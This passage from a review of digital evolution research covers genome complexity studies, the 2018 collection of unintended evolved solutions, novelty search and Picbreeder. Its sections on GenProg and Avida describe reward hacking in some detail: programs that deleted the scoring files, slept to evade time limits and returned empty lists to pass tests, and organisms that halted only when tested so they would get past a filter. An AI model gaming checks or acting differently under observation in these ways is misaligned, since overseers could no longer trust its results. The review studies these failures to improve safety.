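The average mutation was equally harmful in both groups, but mild damage was much less common in genomes from small populations. Mild damage is the most dangerous kind in a small population because selection may fail to remove it. In 22 of the small populations, a beneficial mutation at least halved the share of harmful mutations that were not fatal. All of these beneficial mutations also made fatal mutations more common, which selection removes at any population size.

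In the survival-of-the-flattest experiments, robust types won by outcompeting faster ones. LaBar and Adami propose a different process. A small population can climb towards high fitness through many small improvements, but it will lose them again through drift, so it keeps only the gains that drift cannot easily undo. Their model compares two solutions. The fitter one takes n small steps to reach, and the more robust one takes a single large step but has a fitness lower by ε. A population prefers the robust solution if it is smaller than about

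N = 1 + (n − 1) × ln(1/κ) / (2ε)

where κ is the rate of beneficial mutations divided by their average benefit. If κ is 0.01 and the robust solution is worse by 0.02, the threshold is about 116 organisms when n is 2 and about 460 when n is 5.

To check this explanation, LaBar and Adami prevented harmful mutations. Small populations then became as fit as large ones, but their genomes lost 5% of their fitness in the drift test instead of 1%. So a genome can become robust even if robust organisms never had an advantage over their competitors.

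### Mutation rate, genome size and overlapping genes

High mutation rates, which pushed Aevol's organisms back towards simplicity, also keep genomes short in Avida. In *Evolution of genome size in asexual populations* (2015), Gupta, LaBar and colleagues tested six rates between 0.25% and 10% per instruction. At higher rates, genomes were shorter, contained fewer essential instructions and performed fewer tasks. When the researchers swapped the highest and lowest rates halfway through, the long genomes shrank and the short ones grew.

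At the lowest rate, when a lineage gained a new task, an insertion had occurred within the previous 20 ancestors in 87% of cases and a deletion in 60%. Both kinds of mutation were common, so many of the insertions may have been unrelated to the new task, but the difference suggests that extra code helped.

At high mutation rates, the short genomes used the same instructions for several functions, so a single harmful mutation could damage more than one task. Edlund and Adami's study of robustness had found the reverse, that frequent mutation favored keeping functions separate. One possible reason is that sharing instructions shortens a genome and so reduces the number of errors, which may sometimes matter more than the extra damage each error does.

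Population size and mutation rate have different effects on useful and idle code. Luiselli, Rouzaud-Cornabas and colleagues (2024), in *Genome Streamlining*, separated these effects in Aevol. They started with five lineages that had evolved for ten million generations, with genomes averaging about 14,000 base pairs, 69% of them in genes. They then changed the conditions and let the lineages evolve for another two million generations.

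| Change | Genes | DNA outside genes | Final share in genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 4 times larger | Little change | Shrank | About 80% |
| Mutation rate 4 times higher | Shrank | Shrank more | About 80% |
| Population 16 times larger | Little change | Shrank | About 88% |
| Mutation rate 16 times higher | Shrank | Shrank more | About 88% |

The share of the genome made up of genes depended mainly on the product of population size and mutation rate, but populations with the same product could have genomes of very different lengths. Luiselli and colleagues explain the pattern as a compromise between adapting to the environment and passing on the genome intact.

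Idle code can protect working code in genetic programming, but in Aevol it is a hazard because longer genomes undergo more rearrangements, and a deletion that starts in idle code can extend into a gene. *Structural mutations set an equilibrium non-coding genome fraction*, a 2025 preprint, also examines why so much DNA with no detectable function persists.

Packing genes together can also help preserve a gene that lowers its carrier's fitness. In *Genetic Architecture Promotes the Evolution and Maintenance of Cooperation* (2013), Aevol's organisms could secrete a substance that helped any neighbor but reduced the producer's fitness. An organism that stopped secreting would avoid that loss and still benefit from its neighbors. But if the secretion gene overlaps a vital one, a mutation that disables secretion may also disable the vital gene. If nine out of ten such mutations did so, organisms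 that gained from not secreting would arise only a tenth as often.

This protection lasts only as long as the overlap does. *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture* (2018) objects that earlier arguments about linked traits assumed mutation could not separate them. In principle it can, so a costly gene may eventually lose its protection.

### The bias towards simple structures

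Random mutation can also favor simplicity. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022), Johnston, Dingle and colleagues evolved shapes made of square tiles. Each genome was a 384-bit string that described up to 16 kinds of tile and the labels on their four sides. Starting with one tile, the computer added others wherever their labels matched, until no more would fit.

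Fitness was highest for shapes made of exactly 16 squares. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, and only 17 of them look the same after a quarter turn. These 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over populations. Selection could not have favored them over other 16-square shapes, because all were equally fit.

Johnston and colleagues explain the result by imagining a monkey at a keyboard with M keys. The chance of typing a particular string of 1,000 digits is 1 in M^1000. But if a computer runs what the monkey types as a program, the monkey can produce "01" repeated 500 times by typing a 21-character instruction, which has a chance of 1 in M^21. Similarly, symmetric shapes need only a few instructions, which they reuse. The rest of the genome can vary freely, so many more genomes produce them.

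A general result from information theory puts an upper limit on how often random inputs produce a given output:

P ≤ 2^(−aK − b)

K is an estimate of the output's complexity, and a and b depend on the system. For the tiles, K is the number of different kinds of contact between tiles needed to build the shape. Johnston and colleagues use a = 0.75 and b = 0 as an illustration, which gives a limit of 35% for a shape that needs two kinds of contact and 0.2% for one that needs 12. A simple shape can still be rare, because this is only an upper limit.

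The pattern extends to living things. Symmetric arrangements are far more common among thousands of known protein complexes than among all possible arrangements. RNA molecules 30 bases long could fold into about three million shapes, but the database the researchers used contained only 17,603 of them. How often random sequences folded into a shape predicted fairly well whether it was common in the database. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) found the same bias in biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins designed to illustrate evolution.

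Johnston and colleagues accept that selection can also shape traits. They expect the bias to be weaker for traits that many genes influence. In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022), they accept that asymmetry can be useful, for example in brains, and predict that simple forms will tend to appear earlier in evolution than complex ones.

### Whether the findings conflict

The studies measure different things, and only some of their measures would detect an unnecessarily complicated way of doing a job. The tile experiments therefore may not contradict the complexity ratchet, even though they appear to.

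| Study | What it counts as complexity | Does a roundabout solution score higher? |
|---|---|---|
| Liard and colleagues | Different protein properties; base pairs that affect the phenotype | Yes |
| *Robustness, Evolvability and Phenotypic Complexity* | Working gates | Yes |
| Gupta and colleagues | Essential instructions | Yes, unless they have backups |
| LaBar and Adami | Tasks performed | No |
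| Johnston and colleagues | Kinds of contact in the simplest known genome for a shape | No |

Johnston and colleagues measured the complexity of the finished shape, which they estimated from the simplest genome they could find that builds it, after removing redundant information. Two genomes that build the same shape therefore get the same score, even if one is more complicated. In Aevol, selection pushed every phenotype towards the same simple triangle, and the complexity lay in the genes and proteins that produced it. Both findings can therefore be true of the same organism, which might have a simple phenotype and a complex genome.

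The two groups also agree that the supply of mutations can matter more than which solution is best. Symmetric tile shapes became common because many genomes produce them. Complex organisms became common in Aevol because duplication offered quick improvements, and they became rare when the researchers removed rearrangements.

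## The 2018 collection of unintended solutions

In Aevol, the easiest solution to reach was usually not the best one. When an experimenter decides how solutions are scored, the easiest one that scores highly may not do the intended job at all. Researchers had known this for decades, but they mostly shared stories about it at conferences and in their own labs. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic decided to collect the stories before the people who remembered them retired.

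Lehman and colleagues released the collection in 2018, and the journal Artificial Life published it in 2020. To assemble it, they sent an open call to mailing lists for digital evolution researchers, received 90 submissions and chose 32, which cover the work of more than 50 people. The researchers told their own stories, and everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author. Lehman and colleagues define a surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, and they warn that many results look predictable once somebody has explained them.

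The collection sorts the stories into four classes. The table gives an example of each from earlier experiments.

| Class | Example | What a designer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified score | Sims's falling creatures | Change the score |
| Exploited bug | Sims's swimmers, driven by errors in the simulated physics | Repair the simulator |
| Valid solution beyond expectation | Watson and Ficici's spinning robots | Check the solution and keep it |
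| Convergence with biology | Tierra's parasites | Usually nothing |

Falling over really does move a tall body, so a better simulator would not have prevented the falling creatures' solution. Other solutions exploited software bugs, which need a different repair and can be useful to find. During the development of the video game NERO, simulated robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up walls, which exposed a little-known fault in the game's engine. Another evolutionary search found a fault in the Atari game Q\*bert that even the game's original developers had not known about. Exploiting it raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

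A designer cannot tell from a high score alone whether a result is a bug or a valid but unexpected solution. Babak Hodjat evolved rules for choosing one of several input signals, and some solutions seemed to have too few rules to work. He suspected an error in the scoring, but these solutions gave the right answer for every possible input. The order in which the system evaluated the rules supplied part of the logic.

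Convergence with biology matters more to biologists than to designers. For example, soft robots evolved opposing muscle groups and stiff, bonelike supports. One of Krcah's swimming creatures had a tiny, apparently useless fin, the remains of a large block that had begun to get in the way. Mutation in his system could not remove a body part, so selection had favored shrinking the block.

### Repairs that passed the tests

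Several stories involve GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. It deletes, copies and rearranges a program's code, and scores each variant by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was sorted. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time.

An empty list passes such a test because a list fails only if some number is smaller than the one before it. The tests didn't check that the output contained the same numbers as the input, a requirement that a human programmer would take for granted. The table shows four possible outputs for the input 3, 1, 2.

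| Output | In sorted order? | Same numbers as the input? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Empty list | Yes | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | Yes | No |
| 3, 1, 2 | No | Yes |

Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, described a similar case in a 2013 talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. A web server had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data. The team gave GenProg five tests of the server's other functions, and it closed the hole by removing POST. When the team added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

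In other experiments, researchers scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One program had deleted the text files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when the files were missing, so the rest of the population got perfect scores too. Sims's creatures had become taller over many generations of selection, but here a single variant could ruin the test for everyone because the programs had permission to change the files that determined their scores.

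When researchers limited processor time to catch infinite loops, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which takes almost no processor time. Weimer also describes repairs that made a program crash every time, because two pieces of testing software treated error codes differently and recorded a crash as a pass. He suggests checking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass any given test.

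### Organisms that halted during the test

Charles Ofria ran into a subtler problem in Avida while studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to separate the benefits of robustness from the extra speed that organisms gained by performing tasks. He had Avida pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. This should have kept replication rates from ever rising, but they rose after staying level for a while.

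The test environment always supplied the same input numbers, while the inputs in the main population varied. Some organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's numbers, so they passed the test. They then performed the rewarded tasks in the main population and replicated faster than their ancestors.

Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator, but the organisms did not need to know that anyone was testing them. Ofria's filter deleted faster mutants that behaved the same way in both environments, so the only faster mutants left were those that were fast in the population and slow in the test. Once a lineage had the halting code, later mutations could make it even faster without affecting its test result. The Z80 programs that halted early only during a test evolved under a similar mismatch.

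Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because some organisms now performed a task only part of the time. The table shows how this could benefit an organism if a task doubles its speed.

| What the mutant does | Passes the test with fixed inputs | Passes the test with random inputs | Average speed in the population |
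|---|---|---|---|
| Always performs the task | Never | Never | 2 |
| Halts on the fixed test inputs and otherwise performs the task | Always | Almost never | About 2 |
| Performs the task on half of all inputs | Always or never, depending on the inputs | Half the time | 1.5 |

With random inputs, the test deletes half of the mutants in the last row. The survivors' offspring are tested only if they mutate, and they keep an average speed advantage of 50%.

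Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. Behaving differently in a test no longer helped organisms, because he now measured the speed that gave them their advantage directly, without a separate test.

### Alternating food and stacked atoms

Kai Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. They changed which objects were edible in every generation so networks could not inherit the answers. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed, including the information that identified the objects.

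The researchers had always presented food and poison alternately. A network could therefore get every answer right by alternating its responses, without learning anything about the objects. Randomizing the order solved the problem, because if half of the objects are food, eating every other one is no better than guessing.

In another case, the search exposed an error in a scientific model that experts trusted. William Punch worked with physicists to look for new low-energy structures of carbon, similar to the ball-shaped buckyball molecule. They scored each arrangement of atoms by its energy, using the physicists' model of the forces between carbon atoms. The search found arrangements with very low energy by placing all the atoms at the same point in space.

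A widely used formula for the energy between two atoms, the Buckingham potential, shows how a model can favor something so absurd. If r is the distance between the atoms and A, B and C are positive constants, the energy is

A × e^(−Br) − C/r⁶

The first term represents repulsion and the second attraction. The formula works well at ordinary distances. As r approaches zero, however, the repulsion never exceeds A, while the attraction grows without limit, so the energy falls towards minus infinity. Chemists do not normally apply the formula to atoms at the same point, but that arrangement scores best in a search that can put atoms anywhere. The physicists corrected their model, but the next results violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

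Experts may also leave out requirements that seem too obvious to write down. An evolved lens system performed twice as well as two designs that earlier researchers thought were probably optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 meters thick. In a search for underground rock layouts that would explain the echoes of controlled explosions, a standard geological score favored chaotic piles of rock that no expert would accept.

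### The organism that counted its steps

*A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) describes a surprise that the collection counts as valid. The researchers placed Avida organisms on trails of food to study how memory evolves. An organism could sense what was in its own cell but not what lay ahead. Its reward doubled with each new trail cell it visited, and each step off the trail canceled one doubling. The researchers thought the best strategy was to walk one step past the end and stop, which would leave the organism with half the maximum reward. In one of 50 populations, an organism evolved that could complete some trails without taking that extra step.

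The organism did this by counting its steps. A loop of 16 instructions added one to a register after each step and ended when the register reached 128, after 127 steps. One instruction in the loop set this limit by reading its own position in the genome. The organism's ancestors could not complete these trails until a mutation inserted one instruction before the loop, which moved the position-reading instruction to position 128. Another insertion there would have changed the count again, so the behavior depended on the length of code unrelated to counting.

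The counter was also less general than the collection's summary suggests. It kept the organism from walking one cell too far on right-turning trails, but not on left-turning ones. Both right-turning trails used during evolution happened to have 127 steps after the third turn. When Grabowski and colleagues lengthened one of them, the organism turned back before the end. On an unfamiliar left-turning trail, it went the wrong way at the first corner. It completed an unfamiliar, longer right-turning trail but then failed to reproduce.

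The step counter and the food-and-poison networks both depended on an accidental pattern in the test. Ellefsen's team wanted networks to learn about objects, and alternation let the networks succeed without that learning. Grabowski's team was studying memory, and counting steps uses memory. Whether a solution is valid depends on what the researchers wanted as well as on how the program works.

A story about a robot arm is also hard to classify. Researchers disabled its gripper and evolved ways of moving a small box, expecting the arm only to push it. Some of the evolved movements struck the box in a way that forced the gripper open and let it hold the box. Lehman and colleagues list this under exploited bugs because it defeated the purpose of disabling the gripper. For a robot with a damaged gripper, the same behavior would be a welcome recovery. Another team in the collection was looking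 for this kind of recovery in a six-legged robot. The team asked for a way to walk without any foot touching the ground, which they thought impossible, and a simulated robot flipped over and walked on its elbows.

### What the stories can prove

The collection is good evidence that unintended solutions occur in many different systems. It can't show how often they occur, because the organizers asked for surprising stories and then chose "greatest hits" from them. Nobody knows how many experiments the same researchers had run in total. If they had run 1,000, then 90 stories would mean about one surprise in every 11 experiments. If they had run 100,000, it would be less than one in 1,000.

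Lehman and colleagues argue that the published literature has the opposite bias. Surprise is subjective, and the surprising results were often irrelevant to the question under study or got in the way of answering it. Researchers also tend to describe only their final, successful experiment. These habits make it likely that journals report too few unintended solutions, but we can't tell from them how many are missing. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their results surprise them, which would give a better estimate but would still rely on memory.

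First-hand accounts can also lose important details. The collection leaves out the step counter's failures on new trails, and it overstates how sensitive Thompson's circuit was to temperature.

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined GenProg's reported repairs for a set of 105 defects in real software. GenProg's creators had reported fixing 55 of the defects. For 37 of those 55, none of the repairs gave the right output even on the tests used to accept them. Some tests had checked only whether the program finished without reporting an error.

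That left 18 defects with at least one repair that passed properly, and GenProg had correctly repaired only two of them. Every passing repair for the other 16 (89%) was wrong. Of the 110 repairs that passed, 104 were equivalent to a single change that deleted or disabled part of the program. Some repairs removed useful functions or created new security holes. Qi and colleagues also built a system that could only remove functionality, and it found correct repairs for three defects.

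In this case, the problem was worse than the stories had suggested. But the figure of 89% is weak evidence about other systems, because GenProg could rarely have produced a correct repair, and when a search can't reach a correct solution, any high-scoring solution it finds will be incorrect. A later system could have produced correct repairs for 20 of the defects, but GenProg could have produced only three of those repairs.

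The count also makes the endings of the original stories less reassuring. According to Lehman and colleagues, changing the score or banning certain behavior eventually led to properly repaired programs in all of the GenProg cases they describe. But when Qi and colleagues used corrected and stronger tests to rerun the searches that had produced wrong repairs, they got no repairs at all, correct or incorrect. Repairs also need to be checked for correctness. Several papers had already analyzed GenProg's repairs, but Qi and colleagues could find none that had done this systematically.

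GenProg's creators have since accepted that any set of tests only partly describes what a program should do. However, in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can also judge repairs too strictly by comparing them with a human programmer's. One GenProg repair removed a faulty loop, which limited the program to request codes no higher than 127. The human repair had no such limit, but the program had only 30 codes, so the two repairs behaved identically in practice. They also think that deleting a rarely used function can be acceptable when it closes a serious security hole and nobody is available to write a better repair.

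### Lessons for AI safety

In AI safety research, "reward hacking" means getting a high score without achieving the goal the score was supposed to represent. Lehman and colleagues present their misspecified scores as concrete examples of this, and infer that it is very difficult to predict what behavior an incentive will encourage. They advise researchers to look for loopholes in their own scores as an adversary would, and to watch what evolved solutions do instead of relying on the scores. Krcah discovered by watching that his record jumpers were poles that flipped over. According to the collection, experienced researchers develop better intuitions, but new experiments still surprise them.

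In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, Lehman (2019) considers why these failures have done so little damage. He uses five categories of accident that Dario Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016, and imagines an evolved robot that cleans an office. The table pairs each category with an evolved program that went wrong in a similar way.

| Problem | The cleaning robot | A similar case |
|---|---|---|
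| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase on its way to the goal | GenProg's programs sent so many emails that Amazon warned its creators about spam |
| Reward hacking | Makes messes so that it can clean them up | The sorting program returned an empty list |
| Scalable oversight (when thorough checks cost too much to use every time) | Hides dirt under a rug because a person only glances at the room | Tests accepted any repair that finished without reporting an error |
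| Safe exploration | Breaks a vase while learning not to | GenProg's programs shut down the command shell that had started them |
| Distributional shift (when conditions differ from those in training) | Acts inappropriately in an unfamiliar situation | The step counter failed on new trails |

Lehman observes that researchers usually deal with reward hacking by trial and error, changing the score each time something goes wrong. In a simulation, a failed attempt wastes little more than time, and there is often nothing valuable for a robot to break because simulated worlds tend to contain only what the task requires. He infers that neither condition will hold if evolved systems learn or work among people, where even the first attempt must not cause serious harm.

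This is a stronger reason for concern than the number of stories in the collection, because it doesn't depend on how common unintended solutions are. GenProg provides some support, since its programs ran on ordinary computers instead of in a sealed simulation, and they deleted files and sent real emails.

Lehman mainly suggests involving people in selection, for example by letting them choose which robots reproduce. People soon tire of this work, so he also suggests training models to predict their choices. But such a model would be another score and could have its own loopholes. He also proposes new test environments, such as a maze with deep holes, where researchers could measure how much damage a robot does while it learns. Evolution could also generate unusual situations for testing other AI systems.

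He is more speculative when he looks to nature. He sees cooperation, fear and curiosity, which evolved in animals, as solutions, at least in an abstract sense, to problems such as side effects and unsafe exploration. But natural selection favored these traits because they helped animals leave offspring, and countless animals died in the process. Natural selection is therefore a poor model for a designer who has a particular purpose and must avoid serious accidents.

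Lehman leaves open whether the safety methods developed for other kinds of machine learning would work for open-ended evolution. Many of those methods are meant to give a system a better objective, but some evolutionary systems have no explicit objective to improve.

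## Evolution without a fixed goal, and whether it can be steered

Kenneth Stanley's research group at the University of Central Florida built one such system, a website called Picbreeder where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and got a new set of mutated offspring. Visitors could also publish a picture for others to breed further. The site had no target, and people chose whatever they found interesting.

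Stanley once picked an alien face that another user had bred, because he hoped to breed more alien faces from it. By chance, the eyes moved down until they looked like wheels, and he then bred a sports car (Quanta Magazine, 2019). In slides from 2014, Stanley argued that he could find the car only because he was not looking for it. An alien face does not resemble a car, so somebody who wanted a car would never have chosen the face.

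### Rewarding difference instead of progress

Lehman and Stanley turned this idea into an algorithm in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). Their usual test was a simulated robot finding its way through a maze. If the score is the robot's closeness to the goal, evolution tends to produce robots that get stuck in a dead end near the goal but on the wrong side of a wall. To get out, a robot would first have to move away from the goal, which lowers its score. Researchers call such a score deceptive.

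Novelty search leaves the goal out of the score. The researcher decides how to describe a robot's behavior, for example by its position when time runs out, and the computer keeps an archive of earlier behaviors. It then scores each new robot by its average distance from the most similar behaviors in the archive. *NOVELEAT* gives the formula, which for a behavior x amounts to

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

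where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest archived behaviors. The computer breeds from the robots with the highest scores, adds new behaviors to the archive and repeats the process until a robot happens to reach the goal.

Suppose the goal is at (0, 10), and the archive holds four robots that stopped in a dead end just below it, at (0, 7), (1, 7), (0, 8) and (1, 8). The table compares two new robots, with k set to 3.

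| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Final position | (0, 9) | (6, 4) |
| Distance from the goal | 1.0 | 8.5 |
| Novelty score | 1.5 | 6.3 |

A search for the goal would breed from A, which is stuck, while novelty search would breed from B. Once B's position is in the archive, another robot that stops there scores only 4.1, so selection begins to favor robots that stop elsewhere.

*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) tested this in mazes of increasing difficulty. In the hardest one, scoring robots by their closeness to the goal failed in all 100 runs, while novelty search reached the goal in 48. A related method, which rewards behavior that differs from what one would expect based on recent generations, reached it in 67. Random search never succeeded, so novelty search does more than explore at random.

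However, the researchers designed these mazes to be deceptive. A maze also has a limited number of places to stop, so a search that keeps finding new ones will probably reach the goal eventually. When there are vastly more possible behaviors, a search could keep finding new ones without ever finding a useful one.

### MAP-Elites and the robot on its elbows

Novelty search also ignores how well a robot performs a given behavior. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, 2015) introduced MAP-Elites, a method that keeps both variety and quality. The user chooses a few features that distinguish kinds of solutions, and the computer divides their possible values into cells. Each cell holds at most one solution. The computer repeatedly picks a stored solution, mutates it and measures the offspring's features and performance. The offspring enters the cell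 that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a solution that performs worse.

In this invented example, the feature is the number of legs a robot walks on and performance is its speed in meters per second.

| Offspring | Legs used | Speed | Speed of the cell's occupant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Discarded |
| B | 4 | 0.22 | 0.20 | Replaces the occupant |
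| C | 2 | 0.05 | Empty cell | Kept |

Selecting only for speed would favor A over the other two. MAP-Elites discards A but keeps C, the slowest of the three, because no other robot walks on two legs.

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) describes how a six-legged robot used a map of this kind to recover from damage. The researchers built the map in simulation and sorted ways of walking by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. If each foot has five possible levels, the map has 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. The elbow-walking robot from the 2018 collection filled the cell for zero ground contact on all six feet.

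When the real robot lost a leg, it tried the gait with the best predicted performance, corrected its predictions and tried again. It stopped when a gait's measured performance was more than 90% of the best performance predicted for any remaining gait. The robot usually found a way to compensate within 30 seconds, and always in less than two minutes. A robot arm with the same software did about as well.

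The elbow walk was a surprise, but the computer had a category for it because the researchers had chosen to sort gaits by foot contact. If they had sorted gaits by step length instead, the computer would have kept the elbow walk only if it was the fastest gait with that step length.

### Picbreeder's pictures as goals

Each Picbreeder picture is drawn by a small neural network that calculates a pixel's brightness or color from its coordinates and its distance from the center. The network's neurons use functions such as a sine wave, which produces repeating patterns, and a bell curve, which produces symmetrical ones. An algorithm called NEAT mutates the networks, starting with very simple ones and occasionally adding neurons and connections.

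In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) took six pictures from the site and tried to evolve them again on purpose. They used the same software but replaced the human with a score for resemblance to the target. They ran 20 populations for each picture. Each population had 150 networks instead of 15 and could run for up to 30,000 generations.

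| Picture | Runs that matched it | Average generations, as a goal | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections, as a goal | Connections on Picbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

The one successful search for the eye produced about 726,000 pictures, compared with about 180 on the way to the original. The score could guide a search, since 19 of 20 runs succeeded when Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct wiring for the simplest picture and let only the connection strengths evolve.

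They blame the goal. The skull's ancestors on Picbreeder looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish, so a score for looking like a skull would have eliminated them, and a more accurate score would have done so even faster. Similarly, in the 2003 Avida experiment, EQU never evolved when only EQU earned a reward. A resemblance score also favors networks that correct one part of the picture at a time, and each correction adds structure. Aevol's organisms became complicated in much the same way, by adding genes that each corrected part of the remaining error.

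The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Woolley and Stanley chose pictures that Picbreeder's users had already found. They admit that someone trying to breed the skull again from scratch would almost certainly fail. Their experiment shows that selecting for resemblance was a poor way to reach these pictures, but undirected breeding would not reliably reach a chosen picture either. The maze experiments are better evidence for ignoring a goal, since the researchers fixed the goal before either search began.

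### Two ways to draw a skull

The extra connections suggested that how a network reaches a solution affects how it works inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) examined this directly in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, comparing Picbreeder's networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple with networks they trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, repeatedly calculates how each connection affects the error and adjusts all the connections slightly to reduce it.

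Kumar and colleagues first converted each evolved network into a conventional layered one that performs exactly the same calculation. They needed to do this because gradient descent had failed in all three attempts to train the skull network's original, sparser wiring. They then gave a copy of the layered network random connection strengths and trained it for 100,000 steps. The trained copy's skull looked the same as the evolved one.

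Every neuron in these networks outputs a value for every pixel, so a researcher can display its activity as a picture. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. In the trained network, symmetry seems to appear only in the final output, after 12 layers of irregular patches.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several separate places, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. They call the opposite a "unified factored representation".

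Two ways of calculating a number's absolute value illustrate fracture. The function max(0, x) returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

```
Unified      y = k * (max(0, x) + max(0, -x))
Fractured    y = a * max(0, x) + b * max(0, -x)
```

If k, a and b are all 1, both formulas turn 2 and −2 into 2. Setting k to 1.5 turns both inputs into 3, so the result stays symmetrical. Setting a to 1.5 turns 2 into 3 but still turns −2 into 2. The fractured formula gives the right answers only while a and b happen to be equal.

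Kumar and colleagues ran the same test on the picture networks by changing one connection at a time. In the evolved skull network, changing one connection opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the evolved apple network, changing one connection swung the stem and left the rest of the picture alone. In the trained networks, most changes broke the symmetry or smeared the picture. The researchers hand-picked the printed examples but released the full set. They also changed many connections at once in random directions, in case the trained network was organized in a way that single connections did not reveal. The result was the same.

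Picbreeder's evolved networks were the less tangled ones in this comparison, so evolution does not always produce tangled structure. Edlund and Adami had also found that evolved code became less entangled, though there the cause was frequent mutation.

### What made the networks tidy

Kumar and colleagues expect evolution towards a single fixed target to produce tangled networks too, and cite the oversized ones that Woolley and Stanley obtained. They put more weight on the order in which features appeared than on evolution itself. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, and later changes built on it. People tend to like symmetrical pictures, and NEAT's small early networks can draw little besides regular patterns. The experiment does not separate these causes of early symmetry from the lack of a goal.

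It is also a small experiment, covering three pictures, all notable successes from the site, and each trained network learned only one. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on many skulls might learn symmetry on its own. Their evidence that large language models have the same flaw is indirect. GPT-3, for example, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 could do both, but the researchers could not tell whether it had learned one method of addition or just more separate ones.

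Later work has weakened the case that open-ended search is necessary. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures. One of the resulting networks, which draws a skull, responded more smoothly to changes than the skull network Kumar and colleagues had trained, but none of its connections controlled just one feature, such as the mouth. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organized networks, but only within a narrow range of depths and numbers of connections.

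Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training instead. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the main network's internal activity, and rewarded the main network when its activity was easy to reconstruct. This reward favors regular patterns because they are easier to compress. The butterfly network became visibly more orderly. They also trained a network similar to a language model to divide numbers in arithmetic that wraps around at 97. Such networks often memorize the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the extra reward, the typical network learned to solve new problems in about a twelfth as many training steps.

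Lehman and Stanley both co-wrote that study, which suggests that gradient descent can produce tidy networks without open-ended search. In a separate paper, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), they tested whether tidiness has practical benefits. They repeatedly retrained networks on one half of a symmetrical curve, first with a new slope and then with the old one, and checked the half they had left out. Networks with a unified design forgot much less of that half. They had this advantage only when the new curve was compatible with the design, and a large enough change of slope could break even a unified network.

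### Creativity against control

A designer who sets no goal has less control over what the system produces. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a basic tension between creativity and control. It compares the designer of an open-ended system to the regulator of an economy, who sets rules and incentives but doesn't design the products.

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish the designer's hoped-for outcome, or ideal objective, from the explicit incentives that drive the search. Systems that can learn may also develop incentives of their own. As an illustration, they suppose that biological evolution was meant to create beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive was survival and reproduction, not intelligence. Humans, in turn, pursue things that used to promote reproduction, such as sex and food, but they now use birth control and some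 die of obesity.

AI safety researchers usually treat this kind of gap as a failure. Ecoffet and colleagues think it can also be desirable, because people would have had to give up art, justice and much else to keep maximizing offspring. This is true from a human point of view. But if evolution had been a designer who wanted offspring, birth control would have been a loss of control, and the designer of an AI system would be in the same position.

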